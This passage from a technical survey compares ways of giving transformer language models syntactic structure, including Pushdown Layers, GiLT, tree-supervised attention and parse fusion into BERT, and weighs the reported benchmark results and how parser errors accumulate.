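| LEFTARC | keys+, to, cabinet+ |
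| RIGHTARC | keys+, to+ |
| RIGHTARC | keys+ |

"Keys" is the only word left for predicting "are". UD trees produce the same stack, even though they do not link "keys" to "are". A word stays in the stack until it gets a head, and "keys" has none yet under either scheme.

The design's second hard restriction is that only the last two items in the stack can form a link, so the model can build only projective trees, in which no links cross. In "A book appeared about birds", the phrase "about birds" belongs to "book", but "appeared" stands between them in the stack and has to stay there because it is the head of the sentence. The model therefore has to use a wrong tree. Such sentences are uncommon in English but more frequent in languages with freer word order, where the restriction would matter more.

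### Ordinary attention over a linearised tree

A linearised tree can also go into an unmodified transformer. In the example, 13 symbols precede "are", and the model can use all of them, including "keys" and "cabinet". The brackets show that "cabinet" sits inside a smaller phrase, but the model does not have to use that information.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the brackets might help anyway, partly because predicting them teaches the network about syntax. An opening NP, for example, limits what kind of word can follow. The network may also store a summary of each phrase at its closing symbol, as a Transformer Grammar does, but it can still attend to the original words. They did not test whether the network forms such summaries. In their experiments, ordinary attention did about as well as the masks or better on most measures, and it runs on fast standard attention software that Transformer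 Grammars cannot easily use.

Model designers also choose which symbols mark the grammatical structure. Wang and colleagues tried repeating each closing symbol two or three times, dropping the opening symbols, and merging neighbouring closing symbols into one. Dropping the opening symbols raised the SG score of the 100-million-parameter model from 81.4% to 85.4%, but at 500 million parameters the gain was only 0.2 points, and the models wrote slightly worse summaries of news articles at both sizes. Without opening symbols, the output also no longer determines a single tree, because "Cats chase mice VP) S)" does not show where the verb phrase begins.

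With ordinary attention, the tree is also a weaker explanation of the model's predictions. In a Transformer Grammar, the tree determines which positions can influence a word, whereas an unmodified transformer can generate a correct tree and still predict a verb without relying on it.

All the designs so far share a difficulty in use. They assign a probability to a text together with one tree, while a user usually wants the probability of the text alone:

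p(text) = Σ p(text, tree), summed over all possible trees

A sentence has too many possible trees to add up, so researchers typically sum over about 300 likely ones. This gives a lower bound on the probability and therefore an upper bound on the perplexity, which can distort comparisons between models. Dependency Transformer Grammars had a perplexity of 14.9 and the phrase-based version had 18.4, but Zhao, Lou and Tu point out that there are far fewer unlabelled dependency trees than labelled constituency trees. Three hundred dependency trees therefore probably cover more of the total probability, which alone could produce part of the gap.

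### Recording depth beside the text

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tree out of the text, which contains only words. The model records each word's depth on a separate tape. Depth is the number of phrases the word belongs to in the tree built so far. Along with each new word, the model predicts where to attach it. It can leave the word on its own at depth 0 or join it to an earlier phrase. To join it, the model works backwards through the stack of unfinished phrases, joining one after another until it reaches the chosen phrase. Each join adds one to the depth of every word involved.

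The method uses binary trees, in which every phrase has two parts, so "The keys" forms a phrase of its own here. If the model attaches "cabinet" to that phrase, the tape changes in three steps:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "cabinet" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| After joining "the" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After joining "to" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After joining "The keys" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

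When the model goes on to predict "are", "keys" has depth 2 and "cabinet" depth 3. These depths enter the attention scores. The score that position k gives to an earlier position j is

score(k, j) = (hⱼ + dₖⱼ)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q hₖ

Here hⱼ and hₖ are the network's vectors at the two positions, W_K and W_Q are learned matrices, and dₖⱼ is a learned vector for the current depth of word j. Ordinary attention has the same formula without dₖⱼ. The tape is a soft prior because it imposes no hard constraints, and if depth were useless, training could give every depth the same vector, which would leave the attention weights unchanged. The model still has to commit to attachments as it goes, but it can reduce the risk of a wrong commitment by using beam search, which carries several of the most likely trees forward at once.

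During training, a parser's trees supply the correct tape for every point in the sentence, so the model can process all words in parallel, as a plain transformer does. The model needs more memory, though, because a word's depth changes as the sentence grows, so the network has to store an adjusted vector for every pair of positions.

Murty and colleagues checked that the tape itself helps, not just the extra practice at predicting attachments. They trained models on strings of matching brackets nested up to ten deep and gave the plain model the same attachment task but no tape. On strings nested 15 to 50 deep, the model with the tape chose the right closing bracket 68.3% of the time and the plain model 40.6%. On English agreement with a distracting noun, the tape drew attention away from that noun, and accuracy rose from below 60% to almost 80%. On newspaper text with gold parses, the model's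 trees scored 95.3 out of 100, against 94.7 for the parser that had annotated the training text.

### From trees to graphs

In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to dependency graphs, in which a word can have several heads or none. They wanted to use semantic dependency graphs, which record who does what to whom. In "Anna wants to leave", Anna does both the wanting and the leaving, so a semantic graph can link "Anna" to both verbs, while a dependency tree can link it to only one.

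GiLT (Graph-Infused Layers Transformer) builds its graph as it generates words. After it chooses each word, a small added network scores every possible link between that word and the earlier ones, in both directions. The model also predicts how many links to add, and adds the ones with the highest scores. Fixing the number first keeps beam search manageable, because the model doesn't have to consider every combination of links.

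From the graph, GiLT computes three features for each word:

- **Degree** is ten times the number of the word's dependents plus the number of its heads. A degree of 21 means two dependents and one head.
- **Distance** is the length of the shortest path from the current word to the word in question. A step from a head to its dependent costs ten and a step from a dependent to its head costs one, so the number also reflects direction.
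- **Depth** is one plus the number of links between the word and the root, or 0 if no path to the root exists yet.

The example shows what these features can pick out. Just before the model predicts "are", a graph built from the SUD links gives:

| Word | Degree | Distance from "cabinet" | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| keys | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| to | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 10 | 0 |
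| cabinet | 11 | 0 | 0 |

"Keys" stands out as the only word with two dependents and no head, which is what one expects of a subject still waiting for its verb. Depth contributes nothing yet, because the root link goes to "are". The features enter attention in the same way as the depths in Pushdown Layers:

score(k, j) = (hⱼ + eₖⱼ)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q hₖ

The vector eₖⱼ combines the three features of word j as they stand when the model is at position k. Each layer combines them in its own way. In the networks that Huang and colleagues trained, the attention score has a separate term for relative position, and they added eₖⱼ there.

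### Why GiLT did better with graphs than with trees

Huang and colleagues trained GiLT on newspaper text with four kinds of automatic parse. Three were semantic graphs in different annotation schemes (PSD, DM and PAS), and the fourth was ordinary dependency trees. They also trained a plain model with 252 million parameters and, because GiLT's added parts make it larger, a second plain model with 334 million. The BLiMP scores cover every tenth sentence pair, and the SG scores leave out one small group of tests, so the scores differ from those in other papers.

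| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Plain, larger | 14.7 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| Pushdown Layers | 14.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| GiLT, dependency trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| GiLT, PAS graphs | 15.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| GiLT, DM graphs | 14.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| GiLT, PSD graphs | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |

With PSD graphs, GiLT gained 7.6 points on SG over the plain model with almost no increase in perplexity, and comparison with the larger plain model shows that extra parameters do not explain the gain. With dependency trees, perplexity got worse and SG barely changed. Huang and colleagues at one point attribute this to the limits of trees compared with more flexible graphs. That explanation would fit the view that rigid structure holds a model back, but the evidence for the explanation is weak.

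GiLT doesn't require each word to have exactly one head when it adds links, so a GiLT model trained on trees can produce graphs that are not trees. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they attribute the poor result with trees mainly to their model's failure to exploit the special properties of trees. Dependency Transformer Grammars, which do enforce a tree, scored 81.2 on SG when Huang and colleagues recalculated it using their method, higher than any version of GiLT. Dependency trees were also GiLT's best structure on BLiMP.

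The four versions differ in more than the tree constraint. Different parsers produced the graphs and the trees, and the average number of links per sentence was 16.9 in PSD, 18.8 in DM, 24.6 in PAS and 24.2 in the dependency trees. Each additional link is another chance for a parser error. Huang and colleagues suggest that parser errors explain part of the ranking, although PAS has slightly more links than the trees and still did better on perplexity and SG. A cleaner test would take the PSD graphs, delete links until every word has one head, and train GiLT on the result. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that GiLT's loose way of building structure works well with sparse semantic graphs and badly with dependency trees.

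The table also shows that Pushdown Layers gained much less when other groups rebuilt them. Murty and colleagues reported an SG score of 82.3, compared with 69.5 for their plain model. Huang and colleagues' version gained only 2.5 points, and Wang and colleagues' gained about five. The test conditions differed, but a builder probably can't count on the original gain.

All three of GiLT's features seem to matter for SG. The PSD model scored 75.3 without degree, 75.1 without distance and 73.8 without depth, while perplexity stayed at 14.9. The BLiMP results again differed from the SG results, rising slightly when the researchers removed degree or depth.

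GiLT is faster than Dependency Transformer Grammars because it adds no symbols to the text. With a single candidate structure, GiLT generated 43.0 tokens per second, compared with 24.4 for Dependency Transformer Grammars and 52.6 for the plain model. With 100 candidates, GiLT generated 9.0 tokens per second and Dependency Transformer Grammars generated 0.9. With the 300 candidates that researchers use for careful scoring, GiLT generated 3.5 tokens per second, and Dependency Transformer Grammars ran out of memory.

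### Fitting GiLT into GPT-2

A model that predicts only words can start from an existing plain model. Huang and colleagues replaced the last 12 layers of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with GiLT layers and continued training on the parsed newspaper text. The new parts at first disrupted the network's internal vectors, so the researchers trained it only to predict words for 5,000 steps before adding link prediction. As a control, they trained an unmodified GPT-2 on the same text.

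| Model | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-2, further training on the text | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT-2 with GiLT, same text | 83.2 | 85.5 |

SG rose by 6.1 points, but the control gained 5.2 points from the newspaper text alone, so the graph added at most 0.9. GiLT also beat the control by 0.3 to 1.2 points on four text classification tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a review is positive. Murty and colleagues had earlier added Pushdown Layers to the same GPT-2 and improved results on three of four such tasks, by less than a point each. Adding structure to GPT-2 therefore helped, but much less than the 7.6 points GiLT gained in a model trained from scratch.

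### Training attention to match the tree

Producing trees at the time of use takes a lot of computation, and reducing that computation can greatly lower accuracy. In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024) tested a linearised-tree model on SyntaxGym (SG) using one greedily chosen tree per sentence. It scored 42.2%, while the same kind of model had reached 73.2% in earlier work with a wide beam search. The paper's alternative uses trees only during training and produces an ordinary language model.

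For each word the model has to predict, the method counts the links D between that word and every earlier word in the tree. It turns the counts into target weights that add up to one:

target(j) = exp(−D(next word, j)) / Σᵢ exp(−D(next word, i))

Each additional link divides a word's weight by about 2.7. For predicting "are" in the example, the targets are:

| Earlier word | Links, SUD | Target, SUD | Links, UD | Target, UD |
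|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.18 |
| keys | 1 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.50 |
| to | 2 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.07 |
| the | 4 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.07 |
| cabinet | 3 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.18 |

Under both schemes, about half of the attention should go to "keys". But UD gives the distracting noun "cabinet" two and a half times as much weight as SUD does, so the choice of annotation scheme affects this method, although it made no difference to the stack.

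λ weights a penalty in the training loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's attention weights are from the targets and is zero when they match. Yoshida and colleagues applied it to only one of the network's 144 attention heads, in the last layer, with λ = 0.5. The targets depend on how the next word fits into the tree, information not yet available to the model, so the head has to learn to predict it. In use, the model needs no parser and runs as fast as it would without the penalty.

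The plain model scored 71.7% on SG, the one trained on constituency trees 75.8%, and the one trained on dependency trees 77.1%. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tree types mainly to agreement. In a dependency tree, the subject noun is nearer to the verb than any other word of the subject, while in a constituency tree "The" can be just as near as "keys". Models trained on random distances and on plain distance in the text scored only 69.0% and 70.1%, so the benefit comes from the grammar in the targets rather than from having targets at all.

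Supervising one head worked better than supervising three or more, and accuracy was highest at λ = 0.5, in line with Chen and colleagues' results for BERT. Perplexity worsened steadily as λ grew. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* uses this method because it gives a strong bias when training on little text.

### Models that find their own structure

The designs so far all need a parser during training, and many languages have no good one. Some researchers therefore build networks that have to use a structure but receive no trees, hoping that learning to predict words will also produce a useful grammar. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compares three such networks.

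*StructFormer* (2020) introduced a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. A small network inside it gives each word a height and each gap between neighbouring words a distance. These numbers determine the probability that one word is the head of another, and the model multiplies its attention weights by probabilities derived from them, so a low probability weakens a connection without cutting it. If drawing on "keys" helps the model recover a hidden "are", training raises the probability of a link between the two words. UDGN (Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network) also learns its links by predicting hidden words, but it proposes them with a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions.

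GPST (Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer) builds binary constituency trees. One part reads the whole sentence, computes vectors for possible phrases and their surroundings, and chooses a tree that helps it recover the words. A second part learns to generate the sentence from left to right, at each step either producing a word or joining the last two phrases according to that tree. GPST can therefore generate text, unlike the other two models.

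Arps and colleagues trained each design three times on about 100 million tokens of English. Runs of the same design differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text, yet they produced substantially different structures. In one StructFormer run, for example, 48% of words had the previous word as their head and 32% the next word, while in another the figures were 32% and 51%. Stopping training too early doesn't explain these differences, because the structures within each run changed little after 50,000 training steps.

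The structures also had little in common with those of a parser. StructFormer's links agreed with a parser's in 14% to 26% of cases, and UDGN's in about 20%. At least 80% of StructFormer's links joined neighbouring words. GPST came closer, scoring 41 out of 100 for matching phrases in one run. Because a parser's tree may not be the only reasonable analysis of an English sentence, Arps and colleagues also used strings of matching brackets, where the correct structure is certain. On strings with 64 types of bracket, UDGN found between 72% and 84% of the links, but StructFormer found under 8%.

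The induced structure did not improve overall accuracy on English grammar either. A plain transformer scored 76.3% on BLiMP, StructFormer 73.5%, GPST 72.4% and UDGN 69.8%. GPST beat the plain model on subject-verb agreement, by 87.6% to 85.6%, and was clearly the best at matching brackets that were far apart, but each training step took almost three times as long. The models had only about 15 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

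An induced structure can still help a model with a task, as it did in one of the systems in Dyer's talk. It might even correctly show what one trained copy of the model did. But if retraining produces a different tree for the same sentence, a person checking the model cannot rely on the tree to describe the sentence's grammar, and has to learn how to interpret each new copy.

### The choices side by side

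Huang and colleagues note that adding symbols to the text makes it harder to convert an existing model. This favours designs that leave the text unchanged. In the table, "candidate structures" means the trees or graphs a model has to evaluate to estimate the probability of a text.

| Design | What it forbids | Needed for training | Needed at use | Adding it to a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
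| Transformer Grammars | Going back to the words of a finished phrase | Constituency parses | Tree symbols in the text, special attention code, candidate structures | Difficult: new symbols and new limits on attention |
| Dependency Transformer Grammars | Going back to a word once it has a head; crossing links | Projective dependency parses | Link symbols in the text, special attention code, candidate structures | Difficult, for the same reasons |
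| Linearised tree, ordinary attention | Nothing in attention | Constituency or dependency parses | Tree symbols in the text, candidate structures | Needs new symbols but no new attention |
| Pushdown Layers | Nothing in attention; the structure must be a binary tree | Constituency parses | An attachment for each word, candidate structures | Yes, shown with GPT-2 |
| GiLT | Nothing in attention; a cap on new links per word | Dependency graphs or trees | Links for each word, candidate structures | Yes, shown with GPT-2 |
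| Tree-Planted Transformers | Nothing | Dependency or constituency parses | Nothing extra | Possible in principle; Yoshida and colleagues trained from scratch |
| StructFormer and UDGN | Nothing outright; weak links reduce attention | Text only | The model's own parser, words on both sides | Arps and colleagues trained from scratch |
| GPST | Phrases with more than two parts | Text only | A choice at each step between a new word and a join | Arps and colleagues trained from scratch |

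## Adding parses to a model that is already trained

Most builders start from someone else's trained model, because training one from scratch is expensive. They can replace some of its layers, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2. Cheaper options are to run a small network over the parse and feed its output to the model, to train the model to parse before training it for its task, or to write the parse into the prompt. Using the small network or the prompt requires running a parser on every sentence the finished system handles. Training the model to parse requires only a treebank and need not slow the model down in use.

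The tests of the small network and of parsing training described here date from 2020 and 2021 and used BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Developers fine-tune such models by training them further on labelled examples of one task. The exact scores are out of date, but the parser errors that determined most of the results still occur.

### A graph network over the parse

Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, added dependency trees to BERT for three tasks. The first, semantic role labelling, finds who did what to whom. Given the verb "sold" in "Anna sold the car in March", a system should label "Anna" as the seller, "the car" as the thing sold and "in March" as the time. The second, named entity recognition, finds names and sorts them into types such as person or place. The third, relation extraction, decides how two things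 named in a sentence are related, for instance as employee and employer. All three are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

Their graph network is a transformer in which each word can attend only to the words it is linked to in the tree. For linked words i and j with vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, it computes

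score(i, j) = (vᵢ W_Q) · (vⱼ W_K)

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and k runs over the words linked to i. Word i then takes in a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. In the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the last word has links to "keys", "are", "on" and the second-last word, "the". If their scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and "cabinet" gets nothing, however relevant it may be. Information travels only one link per layer, but the network has four layers, enough to bring information from "cabinet" to "are", three links away.

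Sachan and colleagues connected this network to BERT in two ways. In late fusion, BERT processes the sentence first and the graph network works on BERT's output. A gate then mixes the two results for each word:

g = σ(W v + b)

output = g × v + (1 − g) × z

Here v is BERT's vector, z is the graph network's vector, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Where g is 0.9, only a tenth of the output comes from the graph network, so training can reduce the parse's influence to almost nothing. The gate is computed from v alone, so it can't directly detect that a particular link is wrong, though it can learn to give parses less weight in general or for certain kinds of word.

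In joint fusion, the graph network runs first, on BERT's input vectors. The model then transforms the graph network's output and adds it to the keys and values in each of BERT's 12 layers. (Attention uses the keys to compute its scores, then averages the values.) The parse can thus affect every step of BERT's processing, with no gate to limit its effect. The matrices that carry the parse into BERT start out random, so joint fusion also disturbs a trained model in every layer, at least early in fine-tuning.

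With gold parses, late fusion raised BERT's role-labelling score on newspaper text from 87.48 to 90.12 F1, and joint fusion raised it to 90.97. The gains were about as large on a second role-labelling dataset. Late fusion also helped a larger model, raising RoBERTa-large from 89.47 to 91.48. Even gold parses didn't improve named entity recognition, where BERT alone scored 89.18 and the two fused models scored 88.97 and 88.94.

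Sachan and colleagues took models trained on newspaper text and tested them on the Brown corpus, which covers 15 genres. With gold parses, late fusion still beat plain BERT, by 83.9 to 81.5. But both models lost 6.9% of their newspaper score, so the trees did not reduce the loss from the change of genre. One might have expected them to, because grammar varies less than vocabulary.

The relation extraction data had no gold parses, so both fusion models used the output of a standard parser. Late fusion scored 77.38, compared with 77.09 for BERT alone, while joint fusion scored only 72.52. Most of joint fusion's loss was in precision, which dropped from 78.0 to 70.2, meaning that more of the relations it reported were not there.

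The experiment can't show whether parser errors caused this fall or whether the gate resisted them, because it has no run with gold parses for comparison. The paper's tentative explanation is the dataset's long sentences. In role labelling, joint fusion with rather poor automatic parses performed about as well as BERT, so parser errors alone don't make it collapse.

### What happened when the parses were automatic

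For role labelling, Sachan and colleagues could compare parses from different sources on the same newspaper sentences. One source was Stanza, a general-purpose toolkit whose parser was trained on web text. The second parser was trained on newspaper text like the test sentences.

| Parses at test time | Words with the right head | Late fusion, F1 | Joint fusion, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | – | 87.48 | 87.48 |
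| Stanza | 84.2% | 87.45 | 87.36 |
| Newspaper parser | 92.7% | 87.39 | 87.52 |
| Gold | 100% | 90.12 | 90.97 |

Raising the share of correct links from 84% to 93% made no difference, but going from 93% to 100% added about three points. The pattern was the same on the second role-labelling dataset. The paper calls its main result "somewhat negative and cautionary", since researchers routinely developed such systems with gold parses and assumed that good automatic ones would do nearly as well.

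Sachan and colleagues suggest that errors in the parses lead the model to ignore them, and that automatic parses mostly repeat information BERT already has. Both could be true. The gold trees evidently contain information that BERT lacks. If this is the analysis of difficult sentences, a parser is likely to get it wrong too, and the links it gets right are those BERT already captures. The gold scores may also overstate the method's benefit. The role labels come from PropBank, whose annotators attached roles to phrases in the same hand-made trees, so a gold tree largely reveals where each role begins and ends.

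How much a wrong link hurts depends on which parses the model was trained on. Sachan and colleagues compared parse accuracy and F1 sentence by sentence. When the late-fusion model was trained on gold parses and then given Stanza's, each additional ten points of parse accuracy was associated with 3.45 more points of F1. When it was trained on Stanza's parses as well, the increase was only 0.75 points. A model trained on gold parses and deployed with a parser therefore relies too heavily on the parser's output. Training on that output avoids this problem, but in these experiments adding parses then brought no improvement.

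The paper's error analysis gives examples of the damage. In two short sentences, a single wrong link appeared alongside two wrong role labels. In a longer sentence, four wrong links appeared alongside a series of wrong labels.

### How parser errors add up

Parser developers usually report accuracy per word, which makes parses look safer than they are. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-word sentence has no wrong link is

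0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average such a sentence contains one wrong link. The table applies the same sum to other sentence lengths and to three measured accuracies.

| Links right | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5% (a strong English parser, 2025) | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 92.7% (the newspaper parser above) | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 84.2% (Stanza above) | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

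Real errors are not independent, partly because a single misreading often produces several wrong links. In "She fed her dog treats", a parser that takes "dog treats" as one thing will wrongly attach both "her" and "dog" to "treats". If errors always came in pairs like this, a 20-word sentence would have ten chances of error rather than 20, and at 95% accuracy it would be fully right about 60% of the time.

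Sentences also differ in difficulty. Suppose a parser gets 99% of links right in half of its sentences and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it parses 82% of the easy 20-word sentences perfectly and only 15% of the hard ones, or 48% overall.

There is some evidence of such clustering. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, looked at where their best parser went wrong in Chinese, and most of the errors fell in sentences with several independent clauses. (Some of these may not be errors, they add, because the clauses can often be joined in more than one reasonable way.)

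*Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision* (Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy for whole sentences. It uses Dutch and a different kind of grammar, in which each word gets a detailed tag describing what it combines with. The parser got 86.6% of the tags right and 58.3% of whole sentences. If errors were independent, that tag accuracy would give 58% only for sentences of about four words. Some short sentences in the test set will have raised the figure, but errors probably also clustered in some sentences, leaving others with none.

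Because parsing errors cluster, more sentences get a perfect parse than the simple sum suggests, but the remaining sentences contain more errors each. These are likely to be the long or unusual sentences for which the builder wanted a parse.

Parsers have improved since 2020. Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write a parse as a table, naming each word's part of speech first, then its head, then the label of the link. Their best model, with about nine billion parameters, found the right head for 95.5% of words in English web text, and both the right head and the right label for 94.1%. An established parser, UDPipe 2.0, scored 93.4% and 91.5%. Among the 17 training languages, this model's share of correct heads was lowest in Chinese, at 89.3%.

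Those figures are for text similar to the training text. In Sachan and colleagues' comparisons on three datasets, Stanza found the right head for 83% to 84% of words, while parsers trained on matching text found it for 93% to 96%. Some of that gap may come from differences in annotation rather than real mistakes. Accuracy can fall further when the language changes. Matsuda and colleagues trained a version of their parser on all 17 languages and then tested it on languages it had not seen. It found the right head for 92.4% of words in Greek and 89.6% in Swedish, but only 72.3% in Vietnamese and 67.9% in Turkish. Before adding parses, a builder should therefore have people check the parses of a few hundred sentences from the actual text, and count the sentences parsed without error as well as the correct links.

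### A more favourable result with masks

Automatic parses did help in *Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which turns each tree into a set of masks that each pick out one relation at one distance. One mask might connect every word to its head, another to the head of its head, and a third to words that share a head with it. With three relations, distances up to 15 and both dependency and constituency trees, a sentence gets 90 masks. The trained model's attention runs once under each mask with the same weights, and a small added layer learns which masks matter for the task.

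Adding tree masks raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, from 80.5 to 81.8 for the large version of BERT and from 86.3 to 86.8 for T5-Large, a stronger model. A control supports the claim that grammar was responsible for the gains. When Bai and colleagues replaced the tree masks with random ones, BERT's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 61.9 to 60.5, the same as without masks. On sentiment and sentence similarity, random masks kept only a small part of the gain.

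The gains for BERT were concentrated in tasks with little training data:

| Task | Training examples | BERT-Large | With tree masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,491 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 5,750 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,551 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 104,744 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
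| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 363,871 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,703 | 86.8 | 86.7 |

This is how a soft prior should behave, and it may explain part of the disagreement with Sachan and colleagues, although they also tested other tasks. Another difference is that Bai and colleagues searched for good training settings for their model on each dataset, while Sachan and colleagues kept the settings that suited plain BERT. The masks also require a lot of computation, because the amount of attention to compute grows with their number.

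### Trees taken from the model itself

If a trained model already holds much of the grammar, a builder could extract trees from it and do without a parser. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) describes a way to do this that needs no probe. Hide word i and record the model's vector at that position. Then hide word j as well and record the vector again. The distance between the two vectors measures how much word i depends on word j:

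impact of j on i = ‖h(i hidden) − h(i and j hidden)‖

After repeating this for every pair of words, an algorithm picks the tree with the greatest total impact.

In *Does syntax matter?*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared such trees with a parser's on a task that seems well suited to syntax. Given "great food but the service was dreadful", a system has to identify the opinions of the food and the service separately, so it must connect each noun to the right adjective. They used three existing systems that rely on dependency trees. These systems represented words with older, fixed vectors that ignore context, so the trees could add a lot of information that the vectors lacked.

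Trees from RoBERTa as released were usually worse than the parser's. More than 70% of their links joined neighbouring words, and they did little better than a trivial tree that chains each word to the next. *Perturbed Masking* had found BERT's trees as good as a parser's for this task, but using only one of the three systems. Dai and colleagues found that the result did not hold for the other two.

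Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the sentiment task and extracted the trees again. Accuracy was about 1.1 points higher on average with these trees than with the parser's. In tweets, the thing judged was on average 3.55 links from the sentiment words in these trees, compared with 4.26 in the parser's.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa had already learned to solve the task, and the weaker systems got some of that solution from its trees, so this result doesn't show that RoBERTa had learned better syntax than the parser. A link from "service" to "dreadful" helps in judging sentiment whether or not a linguist would draw it. As with the self-taught trees in Dyer's talk, the most useful structure for the task was not the grammatical one.

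Dai and colleagues also put the same three systems on top of RoBERTa itself, and these results matter more to a builder. RoBERTa with a simple output layer and no tree scored 87.37% on restaurant reviews, 83.78% on laptop reviews and 77.17% on tweets. Adding a parser's tree improved on these scores by at most 0.4 points, on laptop reviews. On tweets, all three systems did worse with a parser's tree than RoBERTa did without one, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Dai and colleagues suspect that the casual grammar of tweets makes them hard to parse accurately. Trees extracted from the fine-tuned model brought no significant gain either. With a parser's tree and fixed word vectors, the three systems had scored at most 82.14% on restaurant reviews, so replacing the vectors with a trained model helped far more than any tree did.

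### Training the model to parse first

A builder can avoid parser errors in use by teaching the model to parse during training and then using it without parses. In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) added a parsing layer to BERT and RoBERTa and trained the whole network on a human-annotated UD treebank. They then removed the layer and fine-tuned the network for an ordinary task. Both models learned to parse English, finding the right head for 91.9% and 93.0% of words.

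It hardly helped with anything else. In the table, "inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The "hard inference" examples pair sentences that share many words but differ in structure, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor."

| Model | Inference | Hard inference | Paraphrase | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 60.7 |
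| BERT, trained to parse first | 84.4 | 56.7 | 91.9 | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa | 88.4 | 67.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained to parse first | 87.7 | 64.5 | 94.9 | 66.5 |

After further training on the treebank, BERT gained 3.4 points on the hard inference test, where grammar matters most, but RoBERTa lost 2.9. Glavaš and Vulić think RoBERTa, which had trained on far more text than BERT, had already learned what BERT learned from the treebank.

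Learning to parse might have overwritten other knowledge, hiding a real benefit. To check, Glavaš and Vulić froze the original parameters during parsing training and updated only small added layers, called adapters. These models did no better.

Training on parses improved scores in some cross-lingual tests. In these tests, a multilingual model was trained on a treebank of the target language, then on English examples of the task, and finally tested in the target language. Multilingual BERT improved from 52.0% to 57.4% on Turkish questions about causes and effects, and from 61.2% to 65.4% on Chinese ones. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

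But a treebank also contains text. Glavaš and Vulić therefore trained the same model on the same sentences without their trees, simply to predict hidden words:

| Test | No extra training | Parsing | Hidden words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Paraphrase, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Cause and effect, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Cause and effect, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

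In three of the four tests, the text alone accounted for most of the gain. In the fourth, the Chinese cause-and-effect test, the trees added as much as the text. XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model, had been trained on more text in these languages, and its gains from parsing were smaller and less consistent. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with GiLT, the newspaper text alone also accounted for most of GPT-2's gain.

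Training on parsing did change the models. By a measure of similarity between internal states, it altered BERT's upper layers about as much as training on inference did, but in a different way, and it hardly changed the lower layers. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that these tasks may not require the kind of structure found in UD trees.

Training a larger language model to parse also risks weakening its other abilities. Matsuda and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned for parsing "clearly performs worse on other tasks". Mixing other kinds of examples into the training might prevent this, but they had not yet tried it.

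### Parses written into the prompt

Current language models can take a parse as part of their prompt, without further training. Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they explained the role labels and asked for one label per word for every verb in the sentence, but gave no solved examples. In a second version, they added hints from a dependency parse, listing phrases by their position and head word. For "I want to go home", for instance, the hints marked "to go home" as a phrase that no role should split.

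The hints raised F1 from 42.17 to 44.30. According to Youm and colleagues, the model got better at finding where a role begins and ends, not at choosing the right role. In "Fruit that shows a hint of black … fetches the best price", the model had labelled only "Fruit" as the thing that fetches the price. With the hints, it labelled the whole phrase.

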